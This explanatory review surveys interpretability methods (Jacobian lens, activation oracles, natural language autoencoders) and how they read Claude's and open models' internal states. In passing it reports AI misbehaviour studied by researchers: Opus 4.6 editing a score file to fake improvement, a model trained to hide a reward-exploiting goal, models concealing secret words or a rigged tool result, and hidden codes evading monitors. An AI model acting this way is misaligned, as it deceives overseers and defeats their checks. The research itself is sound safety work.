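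### Swapping one word for another

To test whether Claude uses what the lens reads, the researchers measured how much of an activation lay along the J-lens vectors for two concepts, then exchanged the two amounts and left the rest of the activation unchanged. In one test, they asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" was high on the lens's list just before the answer. When they swapped it for "Rugby", Claude said it had been thinking of rugby.

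Some of this success is expected, since the researchers chose the vectors for their effect on the model's output. Swapping an intermediate step that doesn't appear in the output is more informative. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude must identify the animal as a spider. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 such questions, swaps produced the expected new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

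Swapping the unspoken step, "spider", took effect about 17% earlier in the model than swapping the answer, "8", directly. This suggests that Claude uses the step before it has the answer. If the "spider" vector just contained part of the answer, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. Nanda found this evidence convincing for Claude. But in a replication on Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B, the two swaps worked about equally well on some prompts, so the evidence for a separate step is weaker there.

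The researchers then tested whether states outside the J-space could serve the same function. They derived a direction for each concept by averaging activations, without using the lens, and split each direction into its J-space component and the remainder. The table shows how often a swap had the intended effect.

| What the researchers swapped | Item Claude says it thought of | Unspoken step in a question |
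|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component of the concept | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder of the concept | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

(In the first column, a swap counted as a success if the new item was among the model's five most likely answers. In the second, the new answer had to come first.)

The J-space component made up only about 6% to 7% of the variance in the first test and 10% to 15% in the second, yet it produced most of the effect. The last row shows that even the remainder worked mainly by causing later layers to put the concept back into the J-space.

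A single swap could also change the answers to several questions. After the researchers swapped "France" for "China", Claude gave Beijing as the capital, Chinese as the language and Asia as the continent. Overall, only 76 of 192 such swaps worked, or 101 when the researchers doubled the swaps' strength. At normal strength, 42 of the 48 country swaps worked, but none of the 48 number-word swaps did. Claude may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or the lens may have poor vectors for them.

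### Holding something in mind

Claude can change the contents of its J-space when asked, at least to some extent. The researchers told it to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the lens listed "orange" and sometimes "lemon", along with "thinking" and "imagery". When they told it to work out 3² − 2 instead, the lens showed "nine" and, at later layers, "seven". Claude wrote only the copied sentence.

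However, mentioning a fruit or a sum was enough to put it in the J-space on most trials, and telling Claude to focus on it added only a little. Better evidence of control is that a concept appeared less often when Claude was told it was irrelevant than when it was only mentioned. Telling Claude not to think about something hardly reduced how often it appeared.

This control seems to be mostly limited to the J-space. When the researchers told Claude to imagine that some JavaScript code was Python, "python" rose in the J-lens readout. A probe for Python code with its J-space component removed responded strongly to real Python but barely changed under this instruction. So an instruction can change what Claude is disposed to say without changing most of its representation of the text.

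### What Claude does without the J-space

The clearest examples of processing outside the J-space come from giving Claude different tasks that need the same information. The researchers showed it a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. Claude said the passage was in French, and when they asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish. The results were similar across eight passages.

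In the Spanish example, the lens could at least read the relevant information, even when Claude didn't use that copy of it. In another experiment, the information didn't appear in the readout at all. Claude can continue a text with line breaks at about the right width, which requires it to track how many characters are in a line. While it did this, the lens showed no numbers, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties did not move the line break. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared in the lens and Claude answered "46". The same swap changed its answer to "65".

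Claude was using the character count throughout, but the count entered the J-space only when a question called for it. A monitor therefore can't conclude that a model isn't using a piece of information just because the readout doesn't show it. Asking Claude about the count would not reveal what had been in the J-space before, because the question itself changed the state.

The researchers also suppressed the J-space as a whole. At every position, they removed the ten strongest J-lens directions across a band of layers, except those for words Claude was about to say. With the widest band, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero. Predictions on ordinary text changed much less, and Claude could still classify the sentiment of a text, answer multiple-choice questions and find facts in a passage. Its summaries, translations and sonnets became worse than those of the smaller Haiku 4.5.

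Gurnee and colleagues describe the surviving tasks as automatic and the others as flexible, but they cannot predict which group a task will fall into. Their results also don't fit neatly into the two groups. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and TriviaQA, a quiz, both test factual knowledge, but only TriviaQA scores dropped sharply.

The suppression hurt Claude's performance on mathematics problems much less when it could write out its steps than when it had to answer at once. Written steps can apparently do some of what the J-space does. The reverse may matter more for safety, because as models do more reasoning without writing it down, the J-space is one place where a monitor might still find the steps.

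### Unspoken judgments

Some readouts reveal things that the model's output leaves out. In one test before its release, Claude Opus 4.6 had to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead. "Manipulation" appeared in the lens while the model typed the false values. Researchers have also used the lens to look for evaluation awareness.

Gurnee and colleagues also tried the lens on the model that Marks and colleagues had trained to hide its goal of exploiting scoring biases. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared in a comparison model without the goal, or when the researchers used the logit lens on the trained model. But the researchers knew which words to look for. An auditor who saw "reward" and "bias" among 23 other words might not guess what the model was trying to do, because the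 list doesn't show how the words are related.

Nanda expects the lens to be a useful but limited way to generate hypotheses during an audit. A commenter on the review tested it as a detector instead, using a model that silently followed hints. The lens scored 0.746, compared with 0.690 for a classifier based on word counts in the transcript. That gap was smaller than the margin the commenter had set in advance, so it is unclear whether an auditor could learn more from the lens than from the text.

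### Training what a model would say

If Claude reasons with representations of things it might say, changing what it would say should change how it acts. Gurnee and colleagues tested this prediction with counterfactual reflection training. They interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 partway through thousands of tasks, asked it to reflect on its principles, and trained it only on the reflections. They then tested it without asking it to reflect.

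In one test, Claude had to report on work in which an AI agent had made up a software bug. After the training, its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, where 1 is the worst. Words such as "ethical" and "honestly" had become more common in the J-space. Removing 176 related directions raised the score to 0.22, so most of the improvement depended on them. On a second test, deception fell from 0.38 to 0.05, and removing the directions raised it only to 0.23. Nanda liked the technique but thought it gave little support to the paper's main claims, because other theories could have led to the same training.

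### Comparison with a human workspace

The paper's title refers to global workspace theory. According to this theory, many specialized processes in the brain run in parallel without awareness, and information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared workspace, where other processes can use it for speech, planning and reasoning. The J-space looks similar because it holds little at once, and Claude can report its contents and use them for many tasks.

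In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the modern form of the theory, accept much of the comparison but point out differences. Signals in the brain's workspace circulate in loops, while a transformer's layers run in one direction for each token. They also expect the brain to have neurons dedicated to the workspace, whereas the J-space shares its units with everything else.

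Dehaene and Naccache suspect that Claude, like people, can introspect on only some of its processing. They cite Claude's mistaken account of how it adds numbers, but say that researchers haven't yet documented this limit well enough.

Butlin, Shiller and colleagues, in *Consciousness and cognitive access in LLMs* (2026), are more cautious about the word "workspace". They find strong evidence that Claude has some representations with special access to report and reasoning, but less evidence that these form a single connected system. Gurnee and colleagues found that the next layer's MLP amplified J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions. But Butlin and colleagues argue that a method designed to find directions with large effects on the output might find them even if they worked in unrelated ways.

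None of this settles whether Claude has experiences. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on that question, and Butlin and colleagues are very uncertain about it.

### Results on other models

The lens works on a range of open models. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports tests on 19 language models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters. In 18 of them, adding a word's J-lens vector about halfway through the model made that word the top prediction for 92% to 100% of the words tested. In the other, Qwen3 8B, the figure was 52% at that depth but 98.7% deeper in the model. These tests confirm that the vectors promote the right words, which is close to how researchers define them, but they don't test whether these models have anything like a workspace.

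That larger claim is more controversial. *Anthropic's global workvibes theory* summarizes a critique by Hoel, who ran Anthropic's code on open models and found no clear division into early, workspace and output layers. Hoel also objects that the logit lens already captures much of the structure. Gurnee and colleagues agree with the second point and say they chose the boundary between workspace and output layers partly after seeing the data. Nanda's replication was more favorable. The two criticisms don't affect the swaps in Claude, but they make it less certain that other models are organized the same way.

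### Concepts the lens cannot name

The lens can show only concepts with their own token. "Blackmail" is more than one token, so the lens shows "black", and a reader has to guess the rest. Gurnee and colleagues built an extension, the template lens, by averaging activations from passages in which a chosen word comes next. It identifies "blackmail" correctly, but someone has to choose its vocabulary in advance, and, like the tuned lens, it sometimes skips to the answer.

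In roughly the first third of the model, the readouts are mostly noise. Those layers may contain nothing that Claude could put into words, or they may store such content in a form that the lens can't read. Even in the middle layers, some lists make no sense to the researchers, who don't know whether the cause is noise, a concept with no single-token name, or something real that they fail to recognize. A larger vocabulary would help with words like "blackmail", but not with a concept that has no name in any language.

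## Activation oracles: putting questions to an activation

The Jacobian lens produces a list of words, and the reader has to work out how they are related. An activation oracle is a language model that takes an activation and a question in ordinary language in its prompt, and answers in sentences. Unlike a probe, it doesn't need new labels for each new question. But an oracle is a capable language model, so it can give a convincing answer without reading much from the activation.

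### Moving a state into another prompt

The earliest tools of this kind needed no training. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) describes saving a model's state while it reads one prompt and inserting that state while the model reads another. To find out what the state at the word "CEO" represents, a researcher can write a second prompt that repeats a few words, such as "red → red; dog → dog; ?", replace the state at the question mark with the saved one, and let the model continue the pattern. The logit lens is a special case in which the saved state goes straight into the last layer.

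Researchers can ask a different question by changing the second prompt. When they used a prompt for a description, the state at the end of "Alexander the Great" gave Great Britain in early layers, then the Great Depression, and finally Alexander the Great. This shows roughly at which layer the model identifies who the name refers to.

However, the later layers can add information that wasn't in the saved state. If researchers insert the state for "France" into "The capital of X is", the model may answer "Paris" because it learned that fact in training, even if the saved state contained only the country.

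*SelfIE* (2024) also used a model's own language ability to explain its internal states. But ordinary models are not trained to read a middle-layer activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that copies of a model wrote nonsense when given such an activation before being trained to read it.

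### Training a model to answer

In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) trained a model on activations paired with questions and answers. The activations come from conversations in which the assistant is told, for example, to talk like a pirate. A language model given that instruction writes the answers, while the model in training receives only the activations. Sometimes these come only from the user message after the instruction, so the model has to use whatever information attention has carried forward from the instruction.

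In December 2025, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended this method to make a general-purpose tool. Their oracle starts as a copy of the target model. Suppose they have saved three activations from layer 18 while the target read a movie review. The oracle's prompt is then "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?" At each of the first three question marks, they add one of the saved activations, v, to the oracle's own activation, h, in an early layer:

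h′ = h + ‖h‖ v / ‖v‖.

This rescales v to the length of h, so that activations from different layers reach the oracle at a similar strength. It also discards the original length, so in the three-number network the oracle would receive the same input for two units of French, (1.2, 1.6, 0), as for one unit, (0.6, 0.8, 0).

The training set has about a million examples. About 64,000 come from Pan and colleagues' data, and 336,000 are yes-or-no questions about properties such as a sentence's tense or whether a statement is true. In the other 600,000, the oracle predicts the words before or after the point where an activation was saved. This task needs no labels, so it can use any text and cover many more topics. Even with the total held at 400,000 examples, an oracle trained with 60% context prediction did better on most tests than one trained only on questions, so the benefit doesn't come only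 from having more data.

### Finding a secret word

The best-known test uses the game Taboo, in which a player gives hints for a word without saying it. Cywiński and colleagues had trained 20 versions of Google's Gemma 2 9B to play, each with its own secret word, such as "gold" or "moon". The training text never contained the word, so the model had to infer it. Ordinary conversations made up 90% of the training data, which made the secret harder to spot.

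Karvonen and colleagues send one of these models the message "This is a demand, not a request. What is the word?" The model avoids answering. They save its activations from a layer halfway through the model, insert them into the oracle's prompt, and ask "What is the secret word in this text?" They count the answer as correct if it gives the word.

The oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internal states, based on the logit lens. Always giving the same one of the 20 words would score about 5%, so the oracle was getting some real information from the activations.

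The oracle did better when it received only the activation at the marker that opens the model's reply. The researchers could discover this because they knew the secret words. An auditor who did not know them could not tell which activations worked best, or even that there was a secret word to ask about.

Even a modest success is notable because the oracle had trained only on activations from the original Gemma. "Moon" was not in the message or the question, and the oracle could not have learned from its training which version had which word, so the information must have come from the activations. But all 20 versions started from the same network as the oracle, and narrow training like this can leave traces that are unusually easy to read. Ordinary training changes a commercial model in many more ways at once.

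### Three more hidden facts

Karvonen and colleagues ran three other audits. In one, Gemma models had learned to assume the user was male or female but to deny knowing the user's gender. The oracle beat all the earlier methods on this task. In another, Llama 3.3 70B followed an encoded instruction in its prompt without revealing it. The oracle recovered the instruction 59% of the time, against 52% for the best earlier method that read internal states. But methods that used only prompts did even better, because they could get the model to reveal the instruction.

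The remaining audit tested whether the oracle could describe a change between two models. The researchers trained six models to give risky financial advice, give bad medical advice or encourage dangerous sports. They asked each model and its original version for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, subtracted one set of activations from the other, and gave the oracle the difference. The oracle had never been trained on such differences. An AI agent then read its descriptions and guessed what the new training was about.

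The agent averaged 2 out of 5, the same as with the best earlier method. A score of 2 means it identified the topic, such as finance, but did not detect that the model had become unsafe. Higher scores may not have been possible, since five of the six models showed almost no bad behavior outside their topic.

### Answering from nearby text

Much of what a model is doing can usually be inferred from the text near an activation. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tested whether tools that describe activations reveal anything beyond this text. It used a separate model to turn activations back into text, then had an ordinary language model answer questions from that text alone. If this method works as well as the original tool, answering the questions correctly is no evidence that the tool reads anything except the input.

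The same work introduced a harder test, PersonaQA, which Karvonen and colleagues rebuilt. They trained models on the favorite foods, sports and other attributes of 100 invented people, then gave each model only a name. The oracles for open models identified about 14% of the attributes, compared with 5% without oracle training. The target models got over 80% right when asked directly in the format they had trained on, so an oracle is a poor substitute for questioning a model that will answer.

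Jakkli and colleagues (2026), in *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, tested the publicly released oracles for Alibaba's Qwen3 models. About half of the answers in one sample were too vague to check, and the oracles confidently made things up when pressed for details. Many apparent successes could be text inversion, in which an oracle reconstructs the text near an activation and answers from that. For example, if a model is about to correct itself just after mentioning modular arithmetic, an oracle that recovers those words can say the model is unsure about modular arithmetic without detecting any uncertainty.

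The researchers designed three tasks where recovering text would not help, and the oracles did little or no better than chance on any of them. Asked to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem before the model wrote it, the oracles kept giving the same few numbers, including 10 and 12, whether the answer was 138 or −8,369. They also could not reliably tell whether a model had changed its answer to please the user when its written reasoning never mentioned the user.

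In the third task, the model worked on puzzles that were either complete or missing a necessary fact. The researchers took activations from phrases such as "That means we only need to", which appeared in the reasoning for both kinds of puzzle. The oracle classified both versions the same way in 53 of 54 cases and never identified the missing fact. This test may be too harsh, because if the model hasn't detected the gap, its activations may contain no information about it.

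Taking activations from the same word in both versions of a text doesn't fully rule out text inversion. In one example, a model checked that 17 × 23 = 391 using an algebraic identity and then wrote "Wait". The researchers changed the earlier reasoning to check the last digit instead, and took activations from "Wait" again. The oracle's explanation correctly changed from algebra to digits. But "units digit" appeared just before "Wait", and attention could have carried it forward. All the correct updates in this experiment repeated a keyword from the text just before the chosen activations.

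An oracle can also answer from information stored in its own weights. Qwen3's weights store facts about politically sensitive topics that the model refuses to discuss, and an oracle made from Qwen3 has them too. On some of these topics, the oracle revealed more when it received no activations. Oracle training had apparently weakened the model's censorship, so the oracle's answers were poor evidence of what the target was withholding.

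The oracles did show some promise on tasks closer to their training. When the researchers weakly steered a model toward talking like a pirate, an oracle detected the change before it showed in the model's text. Jakkli and colleagues think the problems can be fixed and recommend that future tests include a run without activations.

### Better training and better tests

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to fix some of these problems in *Building Better Activation Oracles*. They suspected that the questions in Pan and colleagues' data encouraged guessing, because the activations often did not contain the answers. To write new questions, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's written reasoning in two and ask about the second part. Each question should be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. The researchers also used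 activations from five neighboring layers, trained on more of the target's own writing and strengthened the injected vectors.

The researchers tested the resulting oracles on AObench, a new set of tasks that includes finding secret words, predicting numbers and explaining why a model is about to backtrack. One task gives the oracle the same words from different contexts and checks whether its answers differ. On a scale adjusted for guessing, the overall score rose from 0.244 to 0.435, and the new questions made the largest single difference. A score for avoiding false claims rose from 69% to 85%. They still call the gains in capability marginal and say the oracles hallucinate frequently.

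Scoring also explains part of the earlier failure. Qwen oracles tend to answer "no" whatever the question. Suppose an oracle gives "yes" a probability of 10% for honest answers and 30% for answers meant to please the user. It would say "no" every time and be right half the time on a balanced test, even though its probabilities separate the two groups perfectly. On a task of this kind, Bauer and colleagues measured an accuracy of 0.50 but an AUROC of 0.83 for the original oracle. Scoring can't explain the whole failure, since Jakkli and colleagues got an AUROC of only 0.60 on their version.

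Another remedy is to ask the same question repeatedly. On a secret-word test, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When the researchers drew ten answers and kept only cases where at least eight agreed, 94.3% of the remaining answers were right, but this meant discarding four-fifths of the cases. Checking for agreement helps when errors vary between samples, but it would not catch a consistent error, such as an oracle answering "12" to every arithmetic problem.

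Bauer and colleagues trained oracles for specific tasks and found that they could match linear probes, a simpler tool, but never clearly beat them. A model they trained on the same text without the activations performed about as well as the oracle, though they don't consider this result strong evidence. If it holds up, an oracle might still help locate information within a model, but it would add little for someone who can already read the text.

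### Passing answers through a list of concepts

One way to make an answer easier to check is to limit what the answering model can see. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, did this with two parts, an encoder and a decoder. For each token, the encoder scores an activation a against 32,768 directions and keeps the 16 highest scores:

a′ = W_emb TopK(W_enc a + b).

The decoder, a language model, receives a′ and the question. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so its concepts have to be useful for many possible questions. The researchers first train the encoder and decoder together to predict the text that follows an activation, then train the decoder on questions about what a model assumes about its user. They label the concepts separately, as with a sparse autoencoder, so a reader can see which ones were available to the decoder.

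In one experiment, Llama 3.1 8B used a "top-secret shortcut" in its prompt to name a large prime number. When asked about it, the model often generated an explanation involving a clever mathematical trick instead. The decoder was much more likely to reveal the shortcut, and did best without its restriction to 16 concepts. A version of LatentQA, which has no such restriction, was a close second. Removing the restriction also more than tripled how often the decoder identified what the model was about to do on one kind of jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to give harmful instructions. On another jailbreak, the restricted decoder did best, at 50%, compared with less than 30% for the other methods.

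The list of concepts can support a surprising answer from the decoder. Llama sometimes says that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and the decoder mentioned times and dates in about 30% of such cases. Concepts related to dates were among the most active in over 90% of them. Earlier researchers found that suppressing neurons related to dates corrects the error, so there is also evidence that the concept affects Llama's answer.

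The evidence is weaker for the claim that Llama refuses harmful requests because of concerns about legal liability. Llama usually said it was protecting the user, but the decoder cited liability about half the time. In 48 of 50 cases, a highly active concept had a label mentioning legal contexts, but the same label also covered periods, formal contexts and references to future events. Even a precise legal label would not show that liability caused the refusal, since a request for bomb-making instructions could activate legal concepts anyway. The researchers had also asked whether the assistant was "more concerned about the user or itself", which invites an answer about self-interest.

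### Questions that suggest their answers

The wording of a question can affect any oracle's answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles from Claude Opus 4.6 and found that simple rewording moved the oracles' scores up or down by about 10%. One pair of wordings was "Why did the assistant answer with this?" and "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?" The second suggests an explanation, and an oracle can agree with it without finding it in the activation. These oracles were trained with a simple recipe on one narrow dataset, which probably made them more sensitive to wording.

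*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* corrects for one such effect, the order of the options. The researchers ask an oracle whether a model believes it is "in evaluation or in deployment", then reverse the two options and average the results. Suppose the oracle favors "evaluation" by 0.6, but also favors whichever option comes last by 1.0. Its lead for "evaluation" is −0.4 when that option comes first and 1.6 when it comes last, and the average is the correct 0.6. But both versions of the question assume that the model has a belief about this, and averaging can't test that assumption.

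The oracle may also draw a conclusion that the target never reached. Anthropic gives the example of a model that has noticed several clues about a user without concluding that the user is Irish. An oracle asked about the user's nationality might put the clues together itself, so its answer could misdescribe what the model believed even if it was right about the user.

A negative answer is hard to interpret too, because the oracle may be unable to express a concept that is present in the activation. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes such blind spots for particular concepts in fine-tuned oracles. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle's answers are plain text with no sign of certainty, so their tone is little help in interpreting them.

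*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) uses one model to reconstruct a text from the activation without access to the question, and another to answer the question from that text alone. The question therefore can't influence the reconstruction. But because the method relies on text inversion, a state that leaves no trace in the reconstructed text can't affect the answer.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give more weight to unprompted descriptions than to answers to questions. They get these descriptions by training a model to describe activations well enough that a second model can reconstruct the activations from the text. If an oracle is asked whether a model represents its user as Russian, its yes could be a guess. If an unprompted description mentions Russian, the reader at least knows that the idea didn't come from a question.

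## Natural language autoencoders: translating activations into English

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in a few short paragraphs of English, without anyone asking it a question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic published the method in May 2026. They had already used it on Claude Opus 4.6 before that model's release. Slava Chalnev had independently developed a closely related design.

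Like a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder (NLA) learns by compressing activations and rebuilding them, but its compressed form is text. Nobody knows the correct description of an activation, so researchers can't grade descriptions directly. Instead, they train a second model to turn each description back into an activation and measure how closely the result matches the original.

### A round trip through text

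Both parts of an NLA start as copies of the target model. The verbalizer, V, receives an activation h and writes an explanation z. Its prompt asks for a description of a vector, and the activation, multiplied by a fixed number, replaces one token's embedding. The reconstructor, R, reads the explanation and returns ĥ, an estimate of h. For an activation from layer ℓ, it consists of the target's first ℓ layers followed by a learned map. It never receives h, so its only information about a particular activation comes from the explanation.

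Training reduces the average squared error over activations from a large collection of text:

L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖², where z = V(h) and ĥ = R(z).

The researchers first scale every activation to a length of one. As with activation oracles, this makes one unit of French identical to two.

The formula doesn't require z to be true, or even to be English. Training could produce nonsense strings that only the two parts can decode, or the verbalizer could copy the target's input text. It can't copy all of it, because the explanations are shorter than 500 tokens and the training activations come from longer texts. To prevent nonsense, the researchers rely on how training starts and on a penalty for drifting from that start.

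### A warm start from Claude's guesses

Ordinary copies of a model can't read a middle-layer activation in place of a word, so the researchers start by training them on summaries. They cut passages off at random points, save the activation at the last token, and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to summarize the four or five features of the passage that a language model would most need to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to write the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary.

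Claude writes these summaries from the passage alone, without seeing the activation. Its instructions tell it to focus on what the model must be "thinking about". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this instruction is leading and introduces unknown biases. An NLA's explanations therefore read like an account of a model's thoughts partly because Claude's guesses were written that way. The explanations also keep the summaries' layout of short paragraphs with bold headings through the rest of training.

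The choice of summaries may also affect how plausible the explanations are. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which NLAs with different warm starts rebuilt activations about equally well but gave explanations that were not equally plausible.

### Learning from the reconstruction error

After the warm start, the verbalizer writes several explanations for each activation in a batch. The reconstructor then adjusts its weights to bring ĥ closer to h, as in ordinary regression. The verbalizer can't learn in the same way, because it chooses whole words and there is no slightly different word whose effect on the error one could calculate. It learns by reinforcement learning, and each explanation earns the reward

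r = −log ‖h − ĥ‖².

For the open models, training compares each explanation's reward with the average reward for explanations of the same activation. Suppose four explanations lead to errors of 0.05, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.20. Their rewards are 3.00, 2.30, 2.30 and 1.61, which average 2.30. The update makes the first explanation more likely and the last one less likely, and has almost no effect on the other two.

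The verbalizer's full objective also includes the penalty:

average reward − β × KL(V ‖ V₀).

Here V₀ is the verbalizer as it was after the warm start, KL measures how far the verbalizer's word probabilities have moved since then, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty helps keep the English fluent. In some early runs without a warm start, the explanations became garbled while the reconstructions kept improving. Even with the warm start and the penalty, the writing gets steadily worse during training.

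### How much of the activation gets through

The researchers measure progress by the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always returned h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

Suppose the data for the three-number network contain only two activations, (0.6, 0.8, 0) for French and (0.6, 0, 0.8) for legal text. Their average is (0.6, 0.4, 0.4), and each activation's squared distance from the average is 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32. If the reconstructor returns (0.8, 0.6, 0) for the French activation and (0.8, 0, 0.6) for the legal one, each squared error is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. The FVE is then 1 − 0.08/0.32 = 0.75.

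The warm start typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs reach 0.6 to 0.8. FVE grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each further gain takes more steps. FVE measures how good the reconstructor's vector is, and a false sentence can still help to produce a good vector, so an FVE of 0.75 doesn't mean that three-quarters of an explanation is true.

To test whether the explanations also become more informative, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used five tasks where they knew what an activation should contain. Scores on all five improved with training for three Claude models, though sometimes only slightly. For example, Opus 4.6's score on one classification task rose from 83% to 86%. A language model that read only the original text would probably do well on all five tasks, so they are useful for comparing NLAs with each other but don't show that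 NLAs reveal anything new.

Better evidence on that point comes from individual cases where the researchers used an NLA to form a hypothesis and then tested it by another method.

### From rabbit to mouse

In one case, Claude is given the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and tends to end the second line with "rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found in 2025 that Claude Haiku 3.5 represents possible rhymes as soon as the first line ends. At the same point in Opus 4.6, before Claude had written any of the second line, the NLA's explanation repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. The explanation also quoted text that wasn't in the prompt, including a phrase about wearing a white jacket.

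The researchers tested the claim about the rhyme by editing the explanation. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese", ran both versions through the reconstructor, and took the difference:

Δ = R(z_edited) − R(z_original).

Using the difference means that errors common to both reconstructions cancel out. They then steered Claude by adding this direction to its activation at the end of the first line:

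h′ = h + α ‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖.

When α was large enough, Claude stopped using "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". The steering worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd. One compared the hunger to "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

This intervention was on Claude itself, but the edited text contained the word "mouse", and the new direction might have made Claude more likely to say "mouse" anywhere. A second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt contained a rule that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Claude almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward, although the NLA's explanations did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations and steered Claude with the resulting difference at a single token. This made Claude give odd numbers far more often than steering with a random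 vector did. The edit concerned only the reward, so a general push toward the edited words can't explain the switch.

However, small changes to the prompt altered how often Claude gave even numbers, and the researchers could not reproduce the original behavior through Anthropic's public service.

### Replies in Russian

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in a foreign language to a prompt written entirely in English. In one conversation that ended with a reply in Russian, the explanations mentioned Russian long before the reply began, and even before the word "vodka", the most obvious cue in the prompt. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", Claude still answered in Russian.

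They then searched the explanations for language names in five conversations in which Claude had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. Each time, the name of the reply's language appeared consistently and well before the reply, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. The NLA was therefore not mentioning foreign languages at random.

Claude seemed to draw this conclusion from almost no evidence, so the researchers suspected that its training data was the cause. If someone had translated foreign prompts into English but left the responses in the original language, a model trained on these pairs would learn to look for faint signs of a user's "real" language. The researchers later found training data that matched this description.

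The data support the hypothesis well because they exist independently of the NLA. They provide weaker support for a more specific claim in the explanations, that Claude took the user to be a native Russian speaker. Training on mismatched pairs might instead teach a model to represent the language of its next reply without representing anything about the user. The word "Russian" would appear in an explanation in either case.

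### A tool that was off by one

In another case, the user gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem and asked it to use a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and did not mention that the tool had returned a different answer.

The explanations suggested that Claude had worked out 491 before calling the tool and later used this answer instead of the tool's result. An attribution graph supported this. Features for "ends in 91" were active while Claude was still reading the problem. When Claude wrote its answer, these features outweighed a feature for "ends in 92" that came from the tool's output.

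The explanations also mentioned deception and an awareness that something was incorrect, but only at the token where Claude gave the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret this as Claude registering the mismatch, since a plan to deceive should have appeared at earlier tokens. That interpretation is reasonable, but the graph tests only the account of where 491 came from, so the NLA is the only evidence about deception.

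### Looking for a hidden code

The verbalizer and reconstructor train together, so they could learn to encode information in English text in ways that no reader would recognize. For example, the number of paragraphs in an explanation might signal the language of a text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such codes by changing the form of an explanation while keeping its meaning. They paraphrased it, shuffled its points or translated it into French, then gave the new version to the reconstructor. FVE fell only slightly each time, and the drop did not grow during training. Rewriting an explanation to remove its contradictions, or summarizing it in two or three sentences, lowered FVE much more. These changes also remove information, so the larger drop is not clear evidence of a code.

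*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) reports an outside test that supports this. An unrelated model rewrote the explanations from one of the publicly released NLAs. Rewriting an explanation did only 2.1% as much damage as replacing it with the explanation of a different activation.

Neither test would catch every code. Suppose the pair uses "mirror" whenever a story contains a lamp. A paraphrase or a French translation would still mention a mirror, so the reconstructor would still recover the lamp, but a human reader would be misled. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found codes of this kind in small artificial settings where the true content of every activation was known. They appeared in all five runs with standard training.

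Dingeto exposed the codes by using a second reconstructor that had not trained with the pair. Changing a coded word damaged the reconstruction in 53% to 89% of cases with the original reconstructor, but in only 8% to 23% with the new one, while true claims kept their effect. The result shows that reconstruction training can produce such codes, but they may be much rarer in a full-sized NLA, since the toy models are far simpler than Claude and their explanations are filled-in templates.

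### Reliable themes and unreliable details

Confabulation is a more visible problem. To measure it, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary text and had Claude Haiku 4.5 split each explanation into claims and check them against the text. Claims about the theme were right more often than claims about names or details. For a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA correctly identified the subject as records of the Joseon dynasty but also named a source the passage didn't mention. Most of the false claims were, like this one, related to the text.

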